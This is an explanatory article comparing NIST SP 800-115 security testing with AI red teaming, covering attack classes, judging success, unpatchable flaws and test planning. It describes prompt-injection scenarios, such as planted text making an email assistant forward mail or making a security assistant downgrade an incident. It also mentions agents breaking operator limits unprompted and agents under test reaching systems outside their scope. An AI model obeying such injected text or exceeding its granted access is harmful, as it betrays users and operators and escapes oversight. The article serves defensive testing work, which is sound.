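# Security testing of AI systems: NIST SP 800-115, penetration testing and AI red teaming

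## What a security assessment is, and what changes when it covers a machine-learning model

A security assessment determines how well a computer system, network, procedure or person meets stated security objectives. Its best-known form is the penetration test, in which assessors imitate real attacks to find ways around a system's security features. Since about 2022, the companies that build large machine-learning models, and some of the governments that oversee them, have run a related test called AI red teaming, in which testers act as adversaries to find security failures and harmful behaviour in an AI model or product.

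The standard American reference for the conventional kind is Special Publication 800-115 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes computer-security guidance for the US government. This 80-page publication, *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), explains how to plan, carry out and report on a technical security test. It long predates commercial products built on large language models, and its table of contents doesn't mention machine learning. Much of its procedure still applies to AI products, because most of an AI product is ordinary software. The procedure fits badly where it relies on someone having written down in advance what the system should do with each input.

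### The guide and its vocabulary

NIST issued SP 800-115 in September 2008 to replace SP 800-42, the narrower *Guideline on Network Security Testing*. Karen Scarfone and Murugiah Souppaya of NIST wrote it with Amanda Cody and Angela Orebaugh of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. It is written for technical readers who already know the basics, including security staff, programme managers, and system and network administrators. The guide is intended for federal agencies, though anyone else may follow it voluntarily, and it does not cover national security systems. Its legal background is the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, which required agencies to test their security policies and practices at least once a year.

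*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2008) is still the current version in NIST's publication record, which NIST last updated in May 2021. The guide's procedure has aged much better than its tools. It recommends "strong" checksums such as SHA-1, an algorithm that NIST decided in 2022 to retire, and an appendix describes toolkits that ran from a CD.

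That procedure uses three methods. Testing means exercising the thing under assessment in specified conditions "to compare actual and expected behaviors". Examination means inspecting or studying it, mostly through documents, settings and logs. Interviewing means talking to people in the organisation, to understand something or to learn where the evidence is. A firewall, for example, controls which traffic may enter a network. An assessor can examine it by reading its rules, test it by sending forbidden traffic to see whether any gets through, and interview the administrator about why a rule for a long-finished project is still there.

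Testing usually gives a more accurate picture of security than examination does, but any direct contact with a live system can halt it. Organisations therefore tend to rule out techniques that an attacker would readily use. They also have limited time for testing, while attackers can take as long as they like. NIST SP 800-115 concludes that testing is less likely than examination to expose weaknesses in policy and configuration, and it recommends combining the two.

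A whole assessment passes through three phases:

- In planning, the organisation settles which assets to assess, which threats matter and which protections are in place, and agrees the rules of engagement, the signed document that sets out what testers may do.
- In execution, the assessors look for vulnerabilities and, where appropriate, confirm that they are real.
- In post-execution, they trace root causes, recommend fixes and write the report. Radack (2008), in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, NIST's short summary of the guide, puts acting on the recommendations above everything else in this phase.

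The techniques fall into three families. Review techniques mostly involve reading documents, logs, rules and configuration files. Target identification and analysis finds the machines and services on a network and lists their possible weaknesses, generally with automated tools. Vulnerability validation checks whether a suspected weakness exists, and includes password cracking, social engineering (tricking staff) and penetration testing. Assessors combine techniques because no single one gives a complete picture, and a penetration test normally starts from the scan results.

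Penetration testing has its own four-stage cycle within this scheme: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The attack stage loops back to discovery because each success lets the testers see something they could not see before. A password taken from one server may give them access to an internal network invisible from outside, with new machines to list and probe. The course of the test therefore depends on what the testers find, and two competent teams can end up testing quite different parts of the same organisation.

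A product built on a language model would mostly count as an application in NIST SP 800-115, which covers application security in a brief appendix.

### What a trained model is

A trained model consists of a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed sequence of arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training software sets these numbers. It starts from random values, runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for many batches. The trained model can classify images or continue a text, but a programmer can't point to a line of code as the rule for any particular case.

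A language model takes text as input, which the software first splits into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would continue the text. To turn the scores into probabilities, the software divides each score by a setting called the temperature, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum of all the exponentials so that the results add up to one. If there were only three candidate tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, the highest would rise to about 87 per cent and the lowest would fall below 2 per cent. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

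Random sampling of tokens is the main reason the same input can give different outputs. One unlikely draw near the start of an answer changes everything after it, so a model may refuse a request on one run and comply with the same request on the next. Operators can set the temperature to zero so that the software always takes the top-scoring token, but some variation often remains. Computers round when they add long columns of fractions, and the result depends on the order of addition. A busy server that processes many customers' requests together may change that order, and when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding error is enough to swap their ranking. Providers also sometimes update the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

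Two of an assessor's habits work less well on a model. The first is relying on a single probe. A closed port on a server normally stays closed until somebody changes the configuration, so one probe is enough, but a model that refuses a request once may comply when asked again, because its responses are sampled. The second is root-cause analysis, on which the guide's last phase depends. Assessors can hope to trace a conventional flaw to a faulty line of code or a missing patch, but a model's misbehaviour has no faulty line to correct. The developer can train the model further, put a filter in front of it or remove some of its permissions, and each of these may make the misbehaviour rarer or less harmful.

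Examination is also less useful for a model. An assessor can read a firewall's rules and predict what it will let through, but can't predict a model's behavior comparably well by reading its parameters. Researchers can interpret parts of what goes on inside models, but not nearly enough to replace running them. Assessors therefore have to rely more on testing, which SP 800-115 already describes as narrow in scope and short of time.

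### From the model to the AI system

A language model on its own only produces text. Anything else a product does comes from the AI system, which is the model together with the software, data, tools and permissions around it. In an email assistant, for example, the operator's program combines the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and messages fetched from the mailbox into one text, which it passes to the model. If the reply contains a command in an agreed format, such as to search the mailbox or send a message, the program carries it out with the user's permissions, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Filters may screen the model's input and output.

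A finding about a model is therefore different from a finding about a system. Suppose two email assistants use the same model, but one can send messages and the other can only draft them. An attack that makes the model try to forward confidential mail works equally well against the model in both assistants, but in the second, nothing leaves the mailbox until the user presses a button. Conversely, a model that resists every attack in a test may sit behind a badly configured server that gives its stored conversations to anyone who asks. A conventional penetration test would find this server flaw, which conversation with the model would not reveal.

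The email assistant with sending rights is a simple agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. Official US definitions of agents now use unfamiliar terminology. President Trump's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directed all executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order applies to reports, websites, correspondence and policy documents but not to statutes, and that it defines SI as whatever US law already counts as artificial intelligence. That legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. AI companies use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical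 intellect beyond human ability. A federal document on the security of SI systems may therefore concern a spam filter, and replacing "SI" with "AI" throughout doesn't change its meaning. Giella found both terms side by side on agencies' own pages, and California's governor has ordered the state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

With that substitution, the email example closely matches the definition of an agent in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (The NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the agency responsible for the cybersecurity of civilian government and critical infrastructure.) An agent typically consists of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Larger agents may contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. The paper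 also defines a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that break the limits its operator has set, although neither the operator nor any attacker directed it to. This has no counterpart in a 2008 penetration test. Security testing traditionally starts from an adversary, but an assessor of agents also has to allow for serious breaches that involve no adversary.

### Classes of attack

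NIST keeps a separate vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, AI 100-2e2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), provides a taxonomy of attacks and of defences against them. A successor with the same title, SP 2400-102 (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), appeared as a public draft on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the model's life at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It puts new emphasis on agents. NIST (2026) described the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems and pointed to a new index devoted to them.

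The classes that matter most for testing are these.

| Attack class | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input, often imperceptibly, so that a finished model gets it wrong | The input |
| Poisoning | Plants or changes training material so that the model learns a fault | The training data or its sources |
| Data extraction | Recovers private training material from a model's outputs | Permission to send queries, as a rule |
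| Model extraction | Copies a model's parameters or behaviour by collecting its answers | Permission to send queries, usually many |
| Jailbreak | As a user, gets a model to break its developer's rules | The user's own side of the conversation |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that a model processes, which it follows against the wishes of its user or operator | A web page, email or file that the system will take in |

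Evasion is the field's oldest concern, and the standard examples involve image classifiers, such as a model that mistakes one road sign for another because someone has put a few stickers on it. Poisoning differs from the other attacks in that it is over before the assessor arrives. If the fault appears only in response to a trigger the attacker chose, a tester who does not know the trigger may never see it. Examination again has an advantage over testing here, because records of where the training data came from can reveal grounds for suspicion that queries to the finished model would not.

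Jailbreaks and prompt injection differ in who attacks whom, though people often confuse them because both work through text that a model processes. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's rules. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who may never have used the product, and the victim is usually the user. In the email assistant example, the mailbox owner would be jailbreaking the model by coaxing it into writing something forbidden. A stranger would be using prompt injection by sending a message that makes the assistant forward the owner's mail.

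Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection. Web applications used to paste visitors' input directly into database commands, so attackers could type in fragments of commands and the database would run them. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model, however, receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and whether it follows the right part depends on its training. Developers can mark the boundaries between these parts and train models to respect them, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but not impossible. More reliable protection has to come from the surrounding system, such as a program that never sends mail without the user's approval.

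It is debatable whether a jailbreak is a security failure. US federal practice, as Radack summarises it, rates information systems by the security objectives of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A user who persuades a chatbot to write instructions for a crime has compromised none of these, and any harm falls on third parties rather than directly on the system's owner or user. An organisation could reasonably leave such cases to a product-safety team. NIST has instead included them, listing "abuse" among the keywords of its new draft alongside data poisoning, evasion and privacy breach. There is a practical case for this, since largely the same skills and habits uncover jailbreaks and prompt injections, and an agent that users can persuade to break its rules may well also follow malicious instructions in a stranger's email. But it widens the meaning of "security objective", so whoever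 commissions a test has to state which objectives count.

### Red teaming, and who decides what succeeded

Red teaming, as this wider kind of testing is called, takes its name from war games. In American Cold War exercises, blue stood for the home side and red for the Soviet Union, and the red team's job was to think and act as the enemy would. Computer security had a similar practice from the early 1970s, when "tiger teams" tried to break into the military's shared computers on behalf of their owners. Exercises such as Eligible Receiver in 1997 combined the two practices. In that exercise, a team from the National Security Agency posed as a hostile power's hackers and got deep into Defense Department networks. A cyber red team imitates a particular adversary against an organisation's systems, people and defences. Scarfone and colleagues describe a similar approach, covert testing, in which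 senior management knows and consents but the technical staff do not know. Its purpose is to see how much damage an adversary could do rather than to list every vulnerability.

When AI developers adopted the term "red teaming", they dropped much of its earlier meaning. By 2022 researchers at companies such as Anthropic and DeepMind were using it for sessions in which people, or other models, tried to get harmful text out of a language model. These sessions involved no network to break into, no defenders to evade and often no particular adversary to imitate. The term reached a wide public in August 2023 at DEF CON, the annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, where a community group called the AI Village and its partners ran an open contest with White House support. More than 2,000 people each had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt challenges from a set list, such as making chatbots from eight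 developers produce false claims, biased answers or private data. Many of them had no background in security and did not need one, because the attacks consisted of ordinary conversation.

Unlike most conventional penetration tests, the contest needed people to rule on whether an attack had worked. A tester who gains administrator rights on a server can demonstrate them, but when a contestant claims that a chatbot gave a biased answer, another reader may disagree. The 2008 definition of testing is hardest to apply here because it requires comparing actual with expected behaviour. For a language model, the expected behaviour is typically a policy in plain English, with words such as "harmful" or "appropriate" that somebody has to interpret for each output.

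The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Its decisions determine the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under a stated rule. A stricter judge produces a lower rate from the same outputs.

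## How AI red teaming differs from penetration testing

Penetration testing and AI red teaming often examine the same product. Suppose a bank's website has a form for searching past transactions and a chatbot for questions about accounts. A penetration tester finds that the form is open to SQL injection, so typing a fragment of a database command into it brings up other customers' records. An AI red teamer finds that the chatbot can be coaxed into advising a customer on how to keep cash deposits small enough to avoid the reports that banks must file with the authorities. The two findings differ in what the tester has to show for them to be accepted and in what the bank's engineers can do about them.

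The table gives the usual contrasts, most of which have exceptions.

| | Penetration testing | AI red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| What is tested | Networks, servers, applications, sometimes staff | A model's outputs, or the behaviour of the AI system around it |
| What counts as a failure | Access or control the tester should not have | An output or action that a judge finds in breach of a policy or purpose |
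| Repeatability | Usually the same result each time | A success rate over repeated attempts |
| Cause | Usually a line of code, a setting or a missing update | Usually unknown inside the model, sometimes clear in the system around it |
| Repair | Usually a small change that closes the hole | Training, filters or fewer permissions, which make the failure rarer or less harmful |
| Whose harm counts | Mainly the organisation's | Also that of users, third parties and society |
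| Testers' skills | Networks, code, operating systems | Also machine learning, language, and knowledge of the harm in question |

### Failure without a break-in

If a penetration tester uses SQL injection to read another customer's transactions, a screenshot is enough to prove the flaw, because the bank never meant to allow that access. A red team's findings about the bank's chatbot are harder to judge. The bank's policy may forbid "helping customers evade reporting rules", but splitting up deposits to avoid a report is itself an offence in some countries, and the chatbot can't warn a shopkeeper about that offence without describing it. Reviewers may disagree about whether a particular answer informs the customer or helps them evade the rules, and the bank has no complete specification to resolve the disagreement.

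*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes a criterion for cases without unauthorised access. Its example is an assistant in a security operations centre, where an organisation's analysts watch for intrusions. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up current threats, recommends how serious each incident is and can start prepared responses. An attacker plants instructions in material the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant then downgrades a serious incident, which never reaches a human analyst. The attacker has stolen no password and altered no database, so a tester who counted only unauthorised access would have nothing to report, even though the assistant has failed at its main job.

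They therefore count a test as a successful penetration if an attacker could realistically get the AI to behave in a way that defeats an "operational objective" of the system, under a stated threat model, which sets out who might attack and with what aims, access and resources. An operational objective is an outcome the system must preserve even under attack. It may be absolute, such as never taking a destructive action without human authorisation, or a threshold, such as keeping the accuracy of incident ratings above a certain level. A tester has to show a route the assumed attacker could realistically take, the behaviour that resulted and the objective it violated, so a single odd answer is not enough.

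The criterion suits the security assistant, whose job is definite. It helps less with a general-purpose chatbot, whose purpose is too broad to define a single kind of failure. Some of Allahbakhsh and colleagues' example objectives, such as "trustworthy recommendation", also need as much interpretation as "harmful" does. Their definition requires an adversary, but not all AI red teaming does. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) gives two current senses of the term: methodically probing a system as an adversary would, and deliberately provoking a model into undesired or incorrect responses. In the second sense, a wrong answer to an innocent question counts as a finding even though no adversary is involved.

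The attack on the assistant has a precedent in conventional security. In the "confused deputy" problem, an attacker who lacks a privilege tricks a program that has it into misusing it. SQL injection is an example, since the web application is allowed to read the whole database and the visitor isn't. The attack on the assistant is new in that it works through the meaning of a text, so testers can't list in advance the inputs that will cause trouble.

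### Repeating a failure and finding its cause

A tester who repeats a successful SQL injection will normally get the same records again. A chatbot may refuse a prompt that worked before, so AI testers make repeated attempts and report how many succeeded. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) generalizes this difference, saying that traditional systems fail deterministically and AI systems do not. Although a single answer may not recur, a second team that makes enough attempts under the same recorded conditions should get a similar success rate. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) therefore overstates the problem when it calls repeatability "fundamentally contrary" to the way a generative model works and treats an attack success rate as specific to the session that produced it. The review also suggests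 that a series of runs can give an approximate benchmark.

*AI Red Teaming*, a November 2024 post by CISA officials Spring and Bawa, challenges this distinction by arguing that ordinary software has always been unpredictable too. It cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine in which a race condition led to several deaths in the 1980s. A race condition is a software fault in which operations happen in an order the programmers did not intend. It comes and goes with small differences in timing, and the lines of code responsible can be hard to identify. The post's other example is a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX, where changing one or a few bytes of network input could give an attacker total control of the machine.

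These cases refute the claim that conventional software always fails predictably. The Therac-25 fault was erratic, and the NGINX flaw was sensitive to tiny changes in input. However, a language model commonly has both properties as part of its normal behavior, not because of a mistake. Both older cases also involved faulty code that engineers could find and replace.

Spring and Bawa also invoke Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Engineers can still prove that particular programs have such a property, and they have done so for some safety-critical software. Nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model will never give advice on evading bank reports.

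The bank's programmers can trace the SQL injection to a particular line of code, but they can't do the same for the chatbot's advice. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) lists this opacity among the properties that distinguish AI from traditional software. Another is that models succeed and fail in ways people don't predict, whereas common conventional vulnerabilities come from isolated mistakes, such as a misconfigured access control. The paper concedes that some conventional software is also opaque, such as a program supplied without its source code. But the supplier of such a program usually has source code that a programmer can read, while the developer of a language model has no equivalent.

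Part of the cause may still lie outside the model, where engineers can find it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list several possible sources, including how the system assembles its prompts, what permissions its tools have, and how authority is divided between the AI and human operators. For the security assistant, nobody may be able to explain why the model obeyed the planted text, but an engineer can still identify the decision that let it downgrade incidents without review.

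### Flaws that nobody can patch

The bank's programmers can permanently fix the vulnerability in the search form by keeping data separate from commands. They have no equivalent fix for the chatbot, because a differently worded request may still succeed even after retraining or a new filter. Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool an image classifier) for more than a decade but, in Sinha and colleagues' assessment, have made little progress toward models that resist them.

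They also point out that conventional security has had to deal with unpatchable flaws for years. Spectre, which became public in 2018, is a class of flaws in modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and starts running them. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in the processor's fast memory. Another program can time its own access to that memory to work out data it isn't allowed to read. Manufacturers can't remove the prediction without making processors much slower.

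The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) has a different weakness. Networks use it to announce which internet addresses they can reach, and the basic protocol can't check these announcements. A network can therefore announce someone else's addresses and draw in the traffic meant for them. Too much of the internet depends on BGP for anyone to replace it.

In both cases the industry blocks known exploits, makes attacks harder to carry out, and adds layers of protection in case one fails. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI, along with designs that don't depend on the model being secure. Security practice therefore already covers flaws that have no patch.

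The comparison with Spectre and BGP is less reassuring about the prospects for a fix, because the obstacles differ. Engineers understand exactly how Spectre works, but a full fix would slow processors down too much. They have also designed ways to authenticate BGP announcements, but getting thousands of independent networks to adopt them is difficult. With jailbreaks and prompt injection, nobody knows how to make a model reliably immune. AI developers also can't list the wordings that will get past a safeguard, whereas chip designers can identify which operations are exposed to a known form of Spectre.

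Flaws that can't be patched also make findings harder to record. Security databases list kinds of weakness, such as SQL injection, as CWEs, and individual vulnerabilities, such as SQL injection in one version of one product, as CVEs. Sinha and colleagues want the same distinction for AI, with prompt injection as a permanent class and each working instance as a separate vulnerability. Models with freely downloadable weights are a harder case because the developer can't recall or alter existing copies.

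### Whose harm counts, and who can recognise it

Sinha and colleagues describe traditional cyber red teaming as mainly concerned with harm to organisations, such as lost money or damaged reputation. AI red teaming differs in emphasis, since conventional flaws can hurt outsiders too. The SQL injection exposes the bank's customers as well as the bank, and the Therac-25 killed patients. But conventional flaws usually hurt outsiders because a system broke down or someone got into it, whereas a chatbot can do harm while every system works as designed. For example, it could encourage a distressed customer to gamble away their savings without the bank losing any data or its website going down.

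Testers also disagree about whether to assume the adversary is an outside attacker. Developers increasingly worry about agents that act against their operators' intentions without being prompted to, which would make the software itself the adversary. The closest conventional model is the insider threat, a trusted employee who turns against the organisation. In 2025 Sinha and colleagues judged that such systems appeared to pose very little risk, or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. By 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA considered the possibility serious enough to define a "control incident" in their guidance on incident response.

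AI red teaming covers a wider range of harms than penetration testing, so it needs testers with a wider range of expertise. Someone looking for SQL injection needs to know databases and web applications. *AI Red Teaming*, a post by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, adds linguistics, psychology, data science and machine learning for those who test AI. Sinha and colleagues would choose specialists according to the harm, with psychologists or sociologists assessing effects on users and chemists or virologists assessing help with making weapons. A security engineer may be able to get a model to describe laboratory methods but not know whether the description is dangerous or nonsense.

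Srivastava and colleagues report that developers tune safeguards mostly on English, which makes the safeguards weaker against requests in other languages or in a mixture of several. A monolingual team can therefore get a good result while missing the easiest way in. This problem is rare in conventional testing, because a database accepts the same commands whatever language its users speak. AI red teaming can also harm the testers, who may spend their days reading violent or abusive text. Sinha and colleagues recommend limiting this exposure and offering support afterwards, measures that conventional tests, such as those of a search form, rarely require.

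### What the two literatures cover

To support their case for bringing the fields together, Sinha and colleagues sorted 69 papers on cyber red teaming and 99 on AI red teaming by the stages of an engagement that each paper mentions. All of the AI papers mentioned a red team exploiting an AI component, while none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers mentioned several stages central to cyber red teaming: pre-engagement work (agreeing the scope and rules with the system's owner), scanning, vulnerability analysis, and the exploitation of conventional software.

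The counts come from an earlier 2025 review by several of the same researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Srivastava and colleagues describe it as two parallel literature reviews, one for each field. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* repeats the totals but omits the search terms and the rules for including a paper, which affect what the totals mean. If the reviewers counted a paper as AI red teaming only when it described an attack on a model, the selection rule guaranteed the result of 99 out of 99. The zero for cyber papers could also be a result of how papers were selected. The stages missing from the AI papers are more informative, because AI red teaming doesn't by definition exclude scanning a server or signing an agreement first.

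*What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, the security vendor Adversa AI's summary of the review, reports that 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct prompt attacks, about 5 per cent with the databases from which models retrieve information, and 1 per cent with training data. Elsewhere it puts the share of jailbreaking at 85 per cent, so it is safer to take the first figure to mean "most". Srivastava and colleagues also read the review as showing that most efforts concentrate on jailbreaks and similar attacks.

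Published papers are a poor sample of practice. Academics publish attacks that are new, and an academic who tests a public chatbot through its ordinary interface has no client to agree rules of engagement with and no network to scan. Companies and consultancies do much of their testing under confidentiality agreements and never publish it. A published paper may also omit a stage that took place. There is some direct evidence that practice was less divided than it appears in the papers. Spring and Bawa wrote in 2024 that CISA's red-team services already included AI systems in their scope, and that partners had begun to ask the agency for penetration tests of large language models.

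### Is AI red teaming a branch of cyber red teaming?

Sinha and colleagues call AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming. They argue that an attacker who wants a bank's customer records will get in through the search form or the chatbot, whichever is easier. A red team imitates an adversary, so it has to test both. Only a test of the whole system will reveal whether components that are each secure are vulnerable in combination, or whether engineers have built a secure system around an insecure component by controlling what it can do.

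They also argue that cyber red teams already have what AI red teams lack: signed rules of engagement, methods for deciding which attackers to expect, well-maintained tools, and procedures for reporting a flaw to those who can fix it before making it public. Cyber red teams adapted these to the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices, and adapting them to AI should take less work than starting afresh. They expect this discipline to improve jailbreak research, which often aims to raise success rates by a few points without considering whether an attacker could get the same material from a web search. The bank's red teamer would have to consider this too, since the deposit advice may be easy to find online.

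Others hold that AI systems differ in kind from software. Some have proposed separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) with their own rules. They fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance post makes the related points that conventional vulnerability databases do not capture prompt injection and that a model can fail without any flaw in its code. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from a think tank at Georgetown University, treats prompt-based and traditional red teaming as distinct tests. They need different environments and expertise, and neither can replace the other because they assess different things.

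Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not, because attackers take the path of least resistance. This is a good reason to test the search form and the chatbot together, but it doesn't show that their flaws are alike. An attacker may not care which one lets him in, but the owner has to deal with the two differently, and much of the researchers' own paper is about how models are opaque and can't be patched. Their argument is strongest for products that someone would want to break into and weakest for the distressed customer and the chatbot, because that case has no attacker for testers to imitate.

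In July 2026, Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* announced a platform specifically for reporting AI flaws and coordinating the response. The platform is something of a compromise on institutions, because it is specific to AI but experts from an established security institution, the Software Engineering Institute, helped build it. Several people who wrote *From Firewalls to Frontiers* work at the institute.

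Spring and Bawa classify AI red teaming differently, as part of the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI systems, which they treat as part of the same process for software in general. They argue that software engineers have long had to test for safety, reliability in unexpected conditions and erratic behaviour. Automated braking software, for example, has to cope with slick roads and pedestrians who step out without warning. They accept that AI needs different tools and techniques, and object only to creating a separate set of management structures and procedures alongside the existing ones for software.

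That warning against duplication is sensible, but it leaves open how much of the daily work carries over. Their definition of AI red teaming is also unusually narrow because it requires evaluation by a third party, which would exclude the in-house teams that many AI companies call red teams. CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* gives some support to their classification, reporting that some experts consider attacking a model with prompts closer to stress testing than to traditional cyber red teaming. But it also objects that a definition built around prompts leaves out every AI system that doesn't take instructions in ordinary language, such as a fraud detector.

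*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that all of this testing starts too late. It describes red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that began in the military, where it was used to challenge plans before anyone acted on them. After the surprise attack of 1973, for instance, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against prevailing assumptions. AI companies typically test something they have already built. Majumdar and colleagues think this misses the purpose of red teaming, which they see as finding out what people did or failed to do that could lead to failure in real conditions.

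They would have red teams work at two levels, adding to the familiar testing of the model a review of the system's whole life in seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI and have the people responsible state what the system must never do. At design, it would examine how users might come to rely on the system too much and whether anyone could monitor it properly. The teams would include lawyers, managers and specialists in the system's field as well as engineers.

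Much of the work of questioning an AI system's design early resembles what other industries call design review or risk assessment, and a bank that must decide next month whether to launch its chatbot still needs someone to attack the finished product. But by the time testers arrive, the bank has already chosen which records the chatbot can read and what it can do without approval. Testers can show that these were poor choices, but reversing them may mean rebuilding the product. Asking questions earlier would also help with the lack of a specification, because it could produce a list of things the system must never do, which anyone judging the test results will need.

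### What organisations mean by the term

Practitioners' definitions of "red teaming" vary just as much. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did AI red teaming or worked closely with it, including in-house staff at technology companies, outside contractors and university researchers. The contractors' account was the closest to penetration testing. One described the job as simulating hackers to find problems in networks and systems, including bugs in the user-facing parts of a website. An in-house tester said his job was to test "the systems and users", meaning their reactions as well as their defences. A risk management specialist compared the work to content moderation done in advance.

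The scope of the work differed too. One participant worked on an AI system that writes comments beneath users' posts on a large social media platform. Four people there divided up a prescribed list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. Another company recruited particularly aggressive ordinary users and placed them among its professional testers. A client who ordered "red teaming" without further detail could get a search for website bugs from one of these organisations and a check of forbidden topics from another.

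In cybersecurity, the red team, which attacks, is usually separate from the blue team, which defends. Several of the organisations that Ren and colleagues studied gave both jobs to the same people. One tester routinely researched threats, simulated attacks, wrote reports and proposed fixes. Combining the roles is efficient and speeds up fixes, but it rules out covert testing, and testers judge defences they may have suggested themselves.

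The participants also disagreed about whom they were protecting. Their answers included teenagers, people who are easily taken in by false information, and "only consumers" of the company's shopping platform. Most had done no user research that might have settled the question. One contractor said his team got a system to invent reports of weather disasters with entertaining details. Managers first thought the material might attract visitors to the product. Later they grew angry and ordered the attacks to stop, and the contractor said they wanted the blue team, the defenders, to win.

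The sample is small and comes from one country. Ren and colleagues recruited partly through participants' own contacts, and more than half of the participants had under a year's experience in red teaming, so the interviews show that usage varies but not how common each meaning is. The real range of meanings is probably wider. The researchers excluded two people who red-teamed AI systems in automated textile factories because they looked for substandard textiles, not harm to users.

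## Planning the test: scope, access and rules

A client who orders "red teaming" can avoid getting the wrong service by writing down what the testers should do. Section 6 of SP 800-115 covers this planning, from an organisation's general policy on assessments to the document that authorises a particular test. Most of it suits an AI product once the planners add a few entries. However, its rules are only for the testers, and in 2026 some AI agents under test got into systems that nobody had meant to include.

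### Policy, priorities and techniques

Scarfone and colleagues start with a standing policy for all assessments. It states what requirements assessments must meet, who approves and carries them out, which method they follow, how often they take place and what records they produce. Senior officials approve the policy, and the organisation reviews it at least once a year. A company that uses AI could add events that trigger a new test, since a supplier may replace the model behind a product between annual assessments.

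The organisation then decides which systems to test first. US agencies rate each system's impact as low, moderate or high, and a high-impact system normally comes first. A moderate-impact system that is overdue for testing may go ahead of a high-impact one with a recent assessment. Timing also depends on the purpose of the test. Assessors may test a system with suspected weaknesses early, to confirm them, or after repairs, to check that the repairs worked.

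Sinha and colleagues advise teams testing AI systems to estimate before the engagement what the system's assets are worth to the organisation and how likely attackers are to exploit them. An agent that issues refunds would therefore take priority over a chatbot that gives out opening hours.

If staff or money run short, the organisation may have to narrow the scope, for example by testing a sample. Scanning a few of several thousand similarly configured computers can be nearly as effective as scanning them all. A sample of prompts gives less assurance, because a model may respond differently to two requests that look equivalent to a person.

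Assessors choose techniques to suit their objective, and Scarfone and colleagues give three examples. Assessors who want to find weaknesses with little risk read the documentation, review rules and settings, look for unauthorised wireless devices and scan the network. To confirm that weaknesses are real, they review settings, scan, and finish with a penetration test that includes social engineering. For an outside attacker's view, they attack first, then read the logs to see whether the organisation's monitoring recorded the attack. The third sequence suits AI agents well, since an agent may misbehave for weeks if nobody reads its logs. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* also begins with objectives and scope, but has testers study the model, its uses and its deployment before they identify threats and design attack scenarios.

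Planners must also choose between testing the live system and testing a copy. NIST SP 800-115 favours a copy, with invented records in place of real ones, when a technique could halt the system or expose personal data. But copies rarely match the original exactly, so assessors may miss weaknesses. A copy of an AI product needs the same model version, standing instructions, filters and tool permissions as the original. It also needs realistic material to read, because an agent may behave differently with an almost empty test mailbox than with years of real correspondence.

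### Viewpoints and levels of access

An external test starts outside the organisation's defences, usually from the internet and with only public information. In an internal test, the assessors start on the internal network and act as a trusted insider or an intruder who has already got in. They normally have an ordinary user's account, but may have an administrator's. If the plan includes both, the external test usually comes first, because the internal test would give the assessors knowledge an outsider would lack.

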